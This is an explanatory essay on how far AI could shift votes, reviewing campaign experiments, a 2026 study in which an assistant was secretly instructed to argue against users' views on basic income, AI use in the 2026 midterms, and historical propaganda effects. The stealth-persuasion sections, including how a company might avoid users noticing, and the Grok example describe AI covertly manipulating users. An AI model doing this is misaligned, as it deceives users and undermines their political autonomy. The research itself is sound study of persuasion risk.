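Campaigns have more success when voters can't rely on a party label. In Kalla and Broockman's pooled studies, contact moved votes by 3.2 points on ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy. In primaries, where a party's supporters choose its candidate, the average was 4.5 points, but the estimate is imprecise and its interval includes zero. Working America's canvass for a mayoral candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary raised his support by about 11 points, measured a week later. This shows that Working America could persuade people, even though it achieved almost nothing in the final weeks of the 2016 general election.

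Campaigns may also be able to persuade voters in contests that are unfamiliar to them. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races and then left flyers about two other contests. The flyers seem to have raised support for a candidate in a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race by about 9 points. Some people may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey that measured support, which would inflate the figure.

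Even in a general election, a campaign can sometimes find people who are about to vote against their own views. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them hadn't realised that the Republican senator did not consistently share it, and the letter moved their votes by about 4 points. Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters, then sent canvassers to the kinds of people who had responded. In one state this yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). Kalla and Broockman warn that such results could be flukes. The method also requires expensive surveys, which most voters don't answer.

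Deep canvassing is a more promising exception. Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) found that it lastingly reduced prejudice against transgender people, though this doesn't show that it changes votes. People's Action, a group that used deep canvassing for Biden in 2020, reported that it increased his vote margin, but the group was evaluating its own work.

Broockman and Kalla also tested what happens when committed partisans hear the other side at length. In late 2020 they recruited about 800 regular Fox News viewers, 92 percent of them Republicans, and paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the viewers took regular quizzes on what they had seen. After 30 days, they had learned things that Fox had covered little, and their attitudes had become more moderate.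 Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, describes the underlying problem as partisan coverage filtering, in which networks report what helps their side and leave out what doesn't. Strong partisans can evidently learn from a hostile source, but the researchers had to pay these viewers to watch it.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Small effects have at least three possible explanations, and each gives a leader with far better AI different prospects.

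| Why effects are small | If one side alone has far better AI | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| People resist persuasion | Little changes, however good the AI is | The listener |
| Rival campaigns cancel out | Large gains until rivals get similar AI | The length of the capability lead |
| Messages are too weak and brief | Gains wherever the AI can hold attention and say something new | Attention, and what voters don't yet know |

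Only resistance implies a hard ceiling on persuasion. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that most mass persuasion fails because people check messages against what they already believe and how far they trust the source. But he also thinks people accept good arguments when they can evaluate them, which implies a low ceiling for poorly supported messages and a much higher one for well-argued messages. Simon applies a similar view to AI in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He expects people to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust.

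The evidence is against the simple form of the cancelling explanation. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, rivals didn't know which voters were in the treatment group, so they couldn't have replied to those voters alone. If canvassing worked and rivals merely offset it, the treatment group should still have differed from the control group, but near election day it hardly did. Advertisements also have small effects in surveys, before any opponent can reply. Some cancelling must occur, since advertising does win a few votes for each side, but a leader that escaped it would gain only those few votes. Competing messages may also limit persuasion by giving voters most of the relevant arguments before the leader's message arrives, and better AI would not change that.

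The evidence also suggests that some voters can be persuaded. If party loyalty were the main obstacle, independents should be much easier to move than partisans. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, though Hewitt and colleagues found somewhat larger effects among independents. More direct evidence comes from Broockman and Kalla's four experiments during the 2020 election, which tested 291 messages on 113,742 people. According to the abstract, reprinted by Democracy Chronicles, people moved more when they knew less about a candidate, and messages with more information were more persuasive. Some people even abandoned their party's candidate.

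These results favour the explanation that ordinary messages are too weak, but only partly because they are short. Doorstep conversations are longer and more personal than advertisements, yet they still barely moved votes near a general election. By then, campaigns seem to have nothing new to say. AI conversations show the same pattern, with much larger shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

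How much mass persuasion can achieve probably depends on how much voters already know. A leader with a large AI advantage should expect modest gains in a presidential race between famous candidates, and larger ones in a referendum on an unfamiliar treaty. Even these expectations may be too high. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) argues that experiments probably overstate campaigns' effects because they isolate one message from the noise of real politics.

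### Winning a close election is not controlling policy

A small effect can still decide a close election. Suppose that 5 million people vote and candidate A beats candidate B by 2,510,000 to 2,490,000, a margin of 0.4 percentage points. Each voter who switches from A to B narrows the gap by two votes, so 10,001 switches would reverse the result. A leader in AI that reached 3 million voters would need a net shift of about one in 300 of them from A to B.

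At Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of one in 800, the campaign would gain only 3,750 switches and B would still lose. An AI three times as persuasive would gain 11,250, and B would win. This would not require superhuman persuasion in Bostrom's sense. Spending money can sometimes have the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote. At that rate, a 20,000-vote margin would cost roughly $4 million.

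The leader also has to pick the right election and commit its effort before it knows how close the result will be. The same 11,250 switches would not change the outcome of a race that A was winning by 3 points.

A party has to keep winning elections to hold on to power. If AI raised a party's chance of winning each election from 50 to 60 percent, and each result were independent of the last, its chance of winning four in a row would rise from about 6 percent to 13 percent. That is a real advantage, but the party would still probably lose at least one of the four, and its successor could reverse the policies the leader wanted.

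The winner may not deliver those policies in any case. A candidate who owes victory to a foreign state or a company still faces a legislature, courts and the next election. Returning the favor with an unpopular policy would also give opponents something new to tell voters. Kalla and Broockman found that unusually unpopular positions are among the few things that could move votes close to a general election.

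## AI persuasion outside paid experiments

If campaign messages achieve little because they are short and tell voters nothing new, an AI that can argue at length might do better. But it still has to get people to talk about politics, and in most experiments on AI persuasion the researchers paid them to. More realistic evidence has recently come from an experiment in which a chatbot slipped political arguments into everyday use, and from the 2026 US midterm elections, when campaigns used AI to make advertisements and text voters.

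### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared overt chatbot persuasion, in which the whole conversation is openly about changing someone's view, with stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot slips its arguments into conversations about other things. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The voters spent at least four weeks getting used to the assistant through tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

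For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, which means regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the assistant was to argue against the person's view, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. For the few people who were neutral, the side it took was chosen at random. The other 1,738 used the assistant without this instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to end with a single overt conversation in which an AI would argue against their view on basic income, and all other participants to end with a chat about autumn. These chats were part of the final survey, which about 81 percent of each group answered. All participants could earn $4 a week for having at least ten conversations, but they chose the subjects themselves.

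| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change on a ballot-style question, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

Velez and colleagues scored the ballot-style question by counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and any other answer as a no. The 1-point stealth effect on that question could easily be due to chance. The effect on the broader three-question measure was barely statistically significant, and only on a test for movement in the intended direction. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

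### Why so little persuasion got through

Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that without these changes it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people.

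The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it fits into so many conversations. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. But the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and some of those mentions barely argued for anything. When the assistant was supposed to oppose the policy, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Only 44 percent of people in the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

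The rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received an argument because of the instruction, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose usual conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The arguments were probably too brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words, while the AI wrote about 212 words in the overt conversation.

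An earlier pilot on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account, then paid users to discuss the subject. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the later stealth effect. The aim was hidden in both studies, but in the pilot people spent a whole conversation on the subject. The pilot's effect had fallen to 0.10 after three weeks, and after about nine the researchers could no longer detect it.

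Some users noticed the stealth campaign. Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, they agreed slightly more that it was biased and that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Their trust in the assistant and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change. The overt chat increased agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade them by about 12 times as much as the stealth campaign did. So a company that argued harder would probably change more minds, but users would also be more likely to notice.

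The experiment tested one cautious instruction on one issue. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the same instruction would probably achieve less in a contest between famous politicians. But Velez and colleagues only gave their model an instruction, while a determined company could train its model to be persuasive and steer it towards biased sources. The company's users also would not have agreed to join a study that warned them they might see persuasive material, as these participants had. The result is strong evidence that a cautious instruction has little effect, but weaker evidence about what a company would achieve if it accepted a higher risk of being found out.

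### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI on a large scale in 2026. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) found at least $19.7 million spent on ads made or enhanced with AI, about 1 percent of all advertising in that cycle's congressional and governors' races. In September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found 164 such ads and almost $80 million in spending. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final figure as $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads.

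These totals are probably too low, because the Wesleyan researchers find AI advertisements partly by looking for disclaimers, and more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The Republicans then suffered heavy losses. Opponents had repeatedly shown James Talarico, a Democrat, in deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people), but he won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

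AI can make an advertisement cheaper to produce, but the viewer still watches a short video and can't ask it anything. Chatbots that text voters are much closer to the conversations that worked so well in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns load a commercial language model with approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day. One candidate who used such a chatbot, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

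Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those kept the exchange going for an hour or more. That is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges for every 100,000 voters targeted. Subtext, a company that helped build one of these systems, advertises a 2 percent response rate from nearly 71,000 texts. Since the company chose that example to attract customers, typical rates may be lower.

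Some people in the texting industry interviewed for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) expected AI to revolutionise campaigning, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve. Voters have started to ignore campaign texts because so many campaigns now send them, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The startup in that article has found, anecdotally, that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI. If this holds up, campaigns would have little reason to hide the AI.

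### Do polling errors reveal whether AI changed votes?

Tadepalli concludes more broadly from the election results that AI persuasion doesn't appear to be what moved voters in 2026. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, he argues, the polls would have missed part of the change and Republicans would have done better than predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

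The midterms have one advantage as a test, which is that Democrats largely avoided AI advertisements, so the two sides' AI efforts can't simply have cancelled out. But polls miss for many reasons, including who answers them and how pollsters guess who will vote. If AI had won Republicans one point at the very end, and other problems had made the polls understate Democrats by five points, the result would have been the same four-point miss.

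Timing also weakens the inference. Campaigns had spent at least $137 million of the $187 million by 21 October. Any voters those advertisements had persuaded by then would have shown up in both the final polls and the results, so only persuasion after the last polls could create a gap between the two.

The likely effect is also too small to detect this way. In the 2020 congressional and state races, the average advertisement moved voting intentions by only about one point, even in surveys where people had to watch it. A four-point polling error would hide an effect of that size, and the effect outside a survey is probably smaller.

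The election results also don't isolate the effect of AI advertisements from that of everything else the Republicans did. Republicans spent $267 million on Senate advertising of all kinds between 28 September and 11 October, compared with the Democrats' $196 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). The AI advertisements may even have lost the Republicans votes, which would still mean that AI affected how people voted. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were presenting the advertisements as typical of a party that "doesn't care about the truth".

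So the polling errors count against a large late swing produced by AI, but they are consistent with either a small gain or none. The low response to the text-message chatbots is better evidence because it shows where persuasion failed.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, which seems at first to favour AI. The estimate is based on a calculation by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which puts the top of the chatbot range at $74.

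Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Each raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then calculated the cost of reaching voters with each.

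For the video, Chen and colleagues used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements, about $50 per 1,000 showings during the 2024 campaign. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in a study, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14 percent. To be cautious, they used the lowest answer, 1 percent, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 showings. At 5 cents a showing, that costs $100 per person persuaded.

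For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid-study website | $2.39 | $48 |

These figures assume that the chatbot keeps its full 5-point effect outside the study, while the video keeps only 1 percent of its effect. The comparison depends on that difference. If both kept 14 percent of their effects, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded and the chatbot between $340 and $530. Someone who has chosen to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube clip to start, so the chatbot's effect should shrink less. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less engaged than those from Prolific.

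These figures are somewhat dated because they come from Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models are more persuasive. If the lasting effect doubled to 10 points, the chatbot's cost per person persuaded would halve. "Persuaded" here means supporting a policy in a survey. Someone who comes to support cheaper college fees for immigrants may still vote for a candidate who opposes that policy.

Each conversation costs between $2 and $4. Running the AI accounted for only about 5 cents of that, and almost all the rest was spent getting someone to start the conversation. An AI leader that could run its AI at a tenth of the cost would save less than 5 cents per conversation.

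Finding enough people would also be hard at any price. When Chen and colleagues advertised $1 for a chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people.

### A funnel from ten million contacts

A rough calculation shows how much each step limits the result. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 10 million voters and 1.7 percent of them respond, leaving 170,000 people. Assume, generously, that all of them have a full conversation and that their agreement with some policy rises by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That is about the average shift in the largest British experiments, according to Simon. Among the people who had talked to an AI in the contest with expert persuaders, about 15 percent of the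 effect remained five to ten months later. Averaged over everyone the campaign contacted, the lasting shift is

0.017 × 10 × 0.15 ≈ 0.026 points.

Attitude points don't measure votes, so this doesn't mean that 0.026 percent of the 10 million changed sides. Chen and colleagues measured a 5-percentage-point rise in the share of supporters after five weeks. If each conversation had that effect, 170,000 conversations would produce 8,500 new supporters of the policy. Fewer people would switch their vote between two well-known candidates.

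The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the calculation | People responding | Initial shift | Share retained | Lasting shift, averaged over 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170,000 | 10 | 15% | 0.026 |
| AI is twice as persuasive | 170,000 | 20 | 15% | 0.05 |
| Conversations take place a month before the vote | 170,000 | 10 | 40% | 0.07 |
| Every respondent goes from neutral to total agreement | 170,000 | 50 | 15% | 0.13 |
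| One person in ten responds | 1,000,000 | 10 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Nothing fades | 170,000 | 10 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Everyone responds | 10,000,000 | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |

Because the steps multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have more room to improve than others. The response rate could in principle rise almost sixtyfold, while the share retained could rise less than sevenfold. An AI that completely converted every neutral person who replied would still achieve less than an ordinarily persuasive one that got replies from one person in ten. Even holding the conversations a month before the vote would increase the result more than doubling the AI's persuasiveness would.

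A capability lead mostly improves the initial shift in opinion, where today's AI already does well. Better AI might also write opening messages that more people answer, but these would still arrive among all the other messages that voters have learned to ignore.

### If the leader controls the channel

The funnel applies to a campaign that has to contact strangers. A company with a popular assistant doesn't have to, because its users start the conversations. A state could gain the same access through a company it controls. If getting people's attention is the main limit on persuasion, an AI leader that already has it might avoid that limit.

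The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives this argument some support. The stealth effect was a little over 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over everyone whose assistant had the hidden instruction, including those who never saw basic income mentioned. The texting funnel has an average effect of 0.17 points before any fading. Controlling the assistant was therefore about seven times as effective per person, even with a deliberately mild instruction. The comparison is rough and probably overstates the assistant's advantage, since the researchers chose an easy issue and paid people to use the assistant regularly.

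As Velez and colleagues acknowledge, an effect of that size might decide a close election if a company had tens of millions of users in one country. Their interval for the ballot-style question also includes shifts of up to 3.7 points. A company could concentrate its effort just before the vote. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for persuasion within 24 hours of the final survey. Those people were not a random group, so the difference may have a cause other than timing.

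A real election might create more openings, since some people, though not many, ask chatbots about politics without being prompted. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

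The company could instead have its chatbot raise the subject unprompted. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone could see that something was wrong. A company that wants to keep its users has to be subtler, which means giving up most of the length and detail that make AI persuasive.

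Feeds and companions avoid some of these limits. A social network's feed chooses what people see next, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade them, and the low exposure in the assistant experiment doesn't apply to it. The midterm results don't apply either, because Tadepalli explicitly excludes cases where an AI controls a platform's recommendations. But feeds mostly show short posts and videos, which have persuaded people less than conversations have, so a feed may reach people more often but with less effect each time.

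An AI companion, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner, has a long time to influence its users and has their trust. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow attached to them. The closest evidence comes from Velez and colleagues' assistant. People who trusted it before the hidden instruction began moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who didn't moved by 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance. But they had used it for only a few weeks, mostly for practical tasks, so these results are a poor guide to how people respond to a companion they have confided in for years.

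## Measured effects of state propaganda and foreign broadcasting

A company with a popular AI assistant controls only one of its users' many sources of news, whereas some twentieth-century governments controlled almost everything their citizens could hear. Several also broadcast to other countries. Economists and political scientists have measured how this propaganda and foreign broadcasting changed votes, party membership and violence. Some of the effects are much larger than those of ordinary election campaigns, so these cases are among the best historical evidence that persuasion can influence a whole population.

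### How terrain separates listeners from non-listeners

Researchers measure a station's effect by comparing places that could receive it with similar places that could not. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would reveal little, because sympathisers are more likely to tune in. Radio signals weaken with distance and hills block them, so one village may receive a station that a similar village nearby cannot. Engineering software can predict the signal at any point on a map from each transmitter's position, height and power.

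The method suits Rwanda, which is hilly almost everywhere. Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) used it to study Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. RTLM's main transmitter stood in a region where extremists from the Hutu majority had their political base, so a simple comparison of near and distant villages would have mixed the effects of radio with those of local politics. Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill blocked the signal.

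Much of Germany is too flat for terrain alone to create enough variation in radio reception, so Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, relied partly on distance from transmitters. Broadcasters had put the transmitters near big cities to reach as many people as possible. Because city and rural voters differed, the researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations and earlier votes. They also checked whether signal strength predicted the results of elections held before radio carried politics, which it should not. Of 120 such checks, 10 found a relationship at the 10 percent significance level, about as many as chance would produce.

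Even a well-designed comparison of villages with and without radio reception can mismeasure a broadcast's effect. Reception is an imperfect measure of listening, since people may own no radio or may walk to a neighbour's to listen. If listeners pass the message on to villages without reception, the comparison understates the effect. It also misses anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a coup backed by a general whom a broadcast persuaded.

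### German radio before and after January 1933

German broadcasters avoided political persuasion until 1929, when the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's interwar democracy, introduced pro-government news and speeches and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler took control of radio after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Adena and colleagues could therefore study the effects of opposite political messages broadcast over much the same network.

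Radio's effect on votes also reversed. In September 1930, each extra percentage point of households predicted from the signal to have a radio subscription reduced the Nazis' gain by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted subscription rate of 18.76 percent, so radio lowered the Nazis' vote share by about 0.217 × 18.76 = 4.1 points. Without it, they would have won about 22.3 percent of the vote instead of 18.2. In March 1933, by the same calculation, radio raised their share by 0.128 × 22.83 = 2.9 points. They won 43.9 percent, and would have won 41.0 without radio.

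Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, assuming four voters listened to each subscribed radio, and compared them with those from earlier research on modern media.

| Source | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| German radio against extremist parties, 1930 | 36.8% |
| German radio for the Nazis, 1933 | 9.8% |
| Fox News Channel, United States | 12% |
| *Washington Post*, United States | 20% |
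| Independent Russian television against the governing party, 1999 | 65% |

The two highest rates are for messages against a party. These are easier to act on than messages in favour of one party, because a voter can choose any other party or stay at home. The Nazis also aimed their 1933 campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

Even 9.8 percent is far larger than the one vote in 800 that Kalla and Broockman found for contact by American campaigns. Part of the gap arises because the persuasion rate excludes people who never heard the message or already agreed with it. The amount of exposure also differed, since campaign contact usually means one letter, call or visit, while a radio station can reach the same household every day.

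Radio had a larger effect on joining the Nazi party. Adena and colleagues estimate that it persuaded 58 percent of the people who joined between February and May 1933. The Nazis were already in government, so broadcasts may have convinced some of these people that Hitler would stay in power, without making them believe in Nazism.

Later in the 1930s, radio carried far more antisemitic propaganda. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 21 percent more deportations of Jews from the average city before 1942, when most deportations still followed denunciations by other Germans. It was also associated with 22 percent more antisemitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper.

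These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. In cities where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, in 1348–1350, radio increased deportations and letters roughly three times as much as in the average city. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. Radio probably changed some people's minds, though not always in the direction the regime wanted, because only telling people that they could attack Jews without punishment should not have reduced hostility anywhere.

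### Hitler's speeches and Nazi schools

Before the Nazis controlled radio, they relied heavily on rallies. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They matched areas he visited with similar areas he didn't, and compared how votes changed from one election to the next. Most estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of all eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically significant.

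The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, restricted the campaign to six days and stayed out of it, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. These gained Hitler one to two percentage points where he held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler’s Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren’t the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, but he still lost heavily. In 1930, his visits lowered turnout by 2.4 points, apparently at the Communists' expense. Selb and Munzert note that this fits historians' accounts of organised violence around Nazi events, so intimidation rather than his speeches may have lowered turnout.

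The comparison would miss any effect that spread nationwide through newspapers, though Selb and Munzert think the Nazis' poor access to the press kept any such effect small. It also measures only what Hitler added to the work of other Nazi speakers and local branches. Even so, his reputation as an orator was a poor guide to how many votes his speeches won. Whoever leads in AI could make the same mistake by assuming that a far more eloquent model would bring far more political influence.

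Nazi schooling had much longer to shape people's beliefs. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. The share of committed antisemites was two to three times as high among those who grew up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. These people had encountered the same ideas at school, in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and in films, and many still held them half a century after the regime fell. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation, by comparison, disappears within a year.

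Voigtländer and Voth compared generations, so their result could partly reflect something else about those years, such as growing up in wartime. But the increase in antisemitism was greatest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, which a general effect of wartime childhood would not easily explain. Nazi teaching seems to have worked best where parents and neighbours already agreed with it.

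### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

RTLM went on air in July 1993 and soon became Rwanda's most popular station. After extremists seized the government in April 1994, it urged Hutus to kill Tutsis and made clear that nobody would punish them for it. At least 500,000 Tutsis died in about three months.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by counting the people later prosecuted in each village. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by people outside such groups. Full radio coverage of a village raised the number of prosecutions there by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. The national effect was smaller because many villages had poor reception or none, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 prosecutions, or 10 percent of the national total, to the station.

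Radio had its largest proportional effect on the militias. By these estimates it accounts for about 22,000 of the 77,000 militia prosecutions and 29,000 of the 432,000 others. Of those 22,000 militia cases, 6,000 came from a village's own reception. The other 16,000 came from reception in neighbouring villages, probably because men who had heard the broadcasts recruited others face to face. This spillover estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be only about a quarter as large.

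Two checks support the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a state station with less extreme content, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so radio access alone doesn't explain the prosecutions. A separate household survey found more deaths among the children of surviving women in villages that could receive RTLM.

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that RTLM drove most of the killing. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he compared the dates on which violence began with four possible maps of the station's range, and none fitted well. Killing started early in many places that the station probably did not reach. Straus also expected the most mountainous prefectures to have poor reception, yet they were among the first to see violence. The evidence from the mountainous prefectures is weaker than it looks, because in Yanagizawa-Drott's data the stronger of the two transmitters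 was on one of the country's highest mountains, in the northwest.

Another criticism is that signal strength is an imperfect measure of who heard the broadcasts. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, summarises an article on the subject in the journal *Civil Wars*. Rwandans often gathered to listen where reception was good, and one militia member used to sit on his shop roof with a radio, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. A village with a poor signal could therefore have many listeners. But this would usually make Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate too low, because some of the "unexposed" villages had heard the message.

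The same article removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model, and the model still predicted violence almost as well. This is evidence against a dominant role for radio, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because a factor that caused one-tenth of the violence may add little to a prediction already based on population, location and other local conditions.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to about the size of RTLM's effect. If the station caused 10 percent of participation, 90 percent would have happened without it, and Straus accepts that its effect was probably "marginal but real". They differ more over how to interpret the estimate. Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider setting of war and violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), discussing an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's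 paper, pointed out that an estimate of radio's local effect cannot disprove that. Every village in the comparison was living through the same war under the same extremist government.

RTLM's message also depended on that government. The station threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and the army and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Listeners who joined in may have believed the propaganda or acted only out of fear.

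### Broadcasting across a border

Foreign broadcasters cannot make such threats so easily, and their audiences can usually turn to domestic stations. Their results have been much less predictable.

Russian television in Ukraine had the effect closest to what a foreign power would want. In 2014 the Ukrainian authorities took Russian channels off cable, but homes near the border could still pick up the analogue signal with an ordinary aerial. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared places with better and worse reception and found that Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian candidates and parties in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections. It seems to have changed how people voted, not just brought more pro-Russian voters to the polls.

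The effect was greatest among people who already leaned strongly towards Russia. Voters with strong pro-Western views moved less, and some moved the other way. Pro-Western candidates and parties won both elections nationally. Russian television may therefore have deepened a division in Ukraine without giving Moscow control over who governed it.

Serbian public radio unintentionally increased hostility to Serbs in Croatia. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014) studied Croatian villages about a decade after the war between Serbs and Croats. Many Croats who could receive the radio listened to it, mostly for its non-political programmes. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti. In a laboratory experiment, exposure to Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs. The broadcasts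 were meant for Serbs in Serbia, and nationalist content that might have pleased them offended Croats.

Most people in communist East Germany could watch West German television, but the area around Dresden was too far from the transmitters. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap and surveys that the regime had kept secret to study the effect of Western television. Surprisingly, people who could watch it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. Kern and Hainmueller suggest that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable. Dresden may have differed from other regions in ways the researchers could not measure, but patterns in exit visa applications were consistent with their finding.

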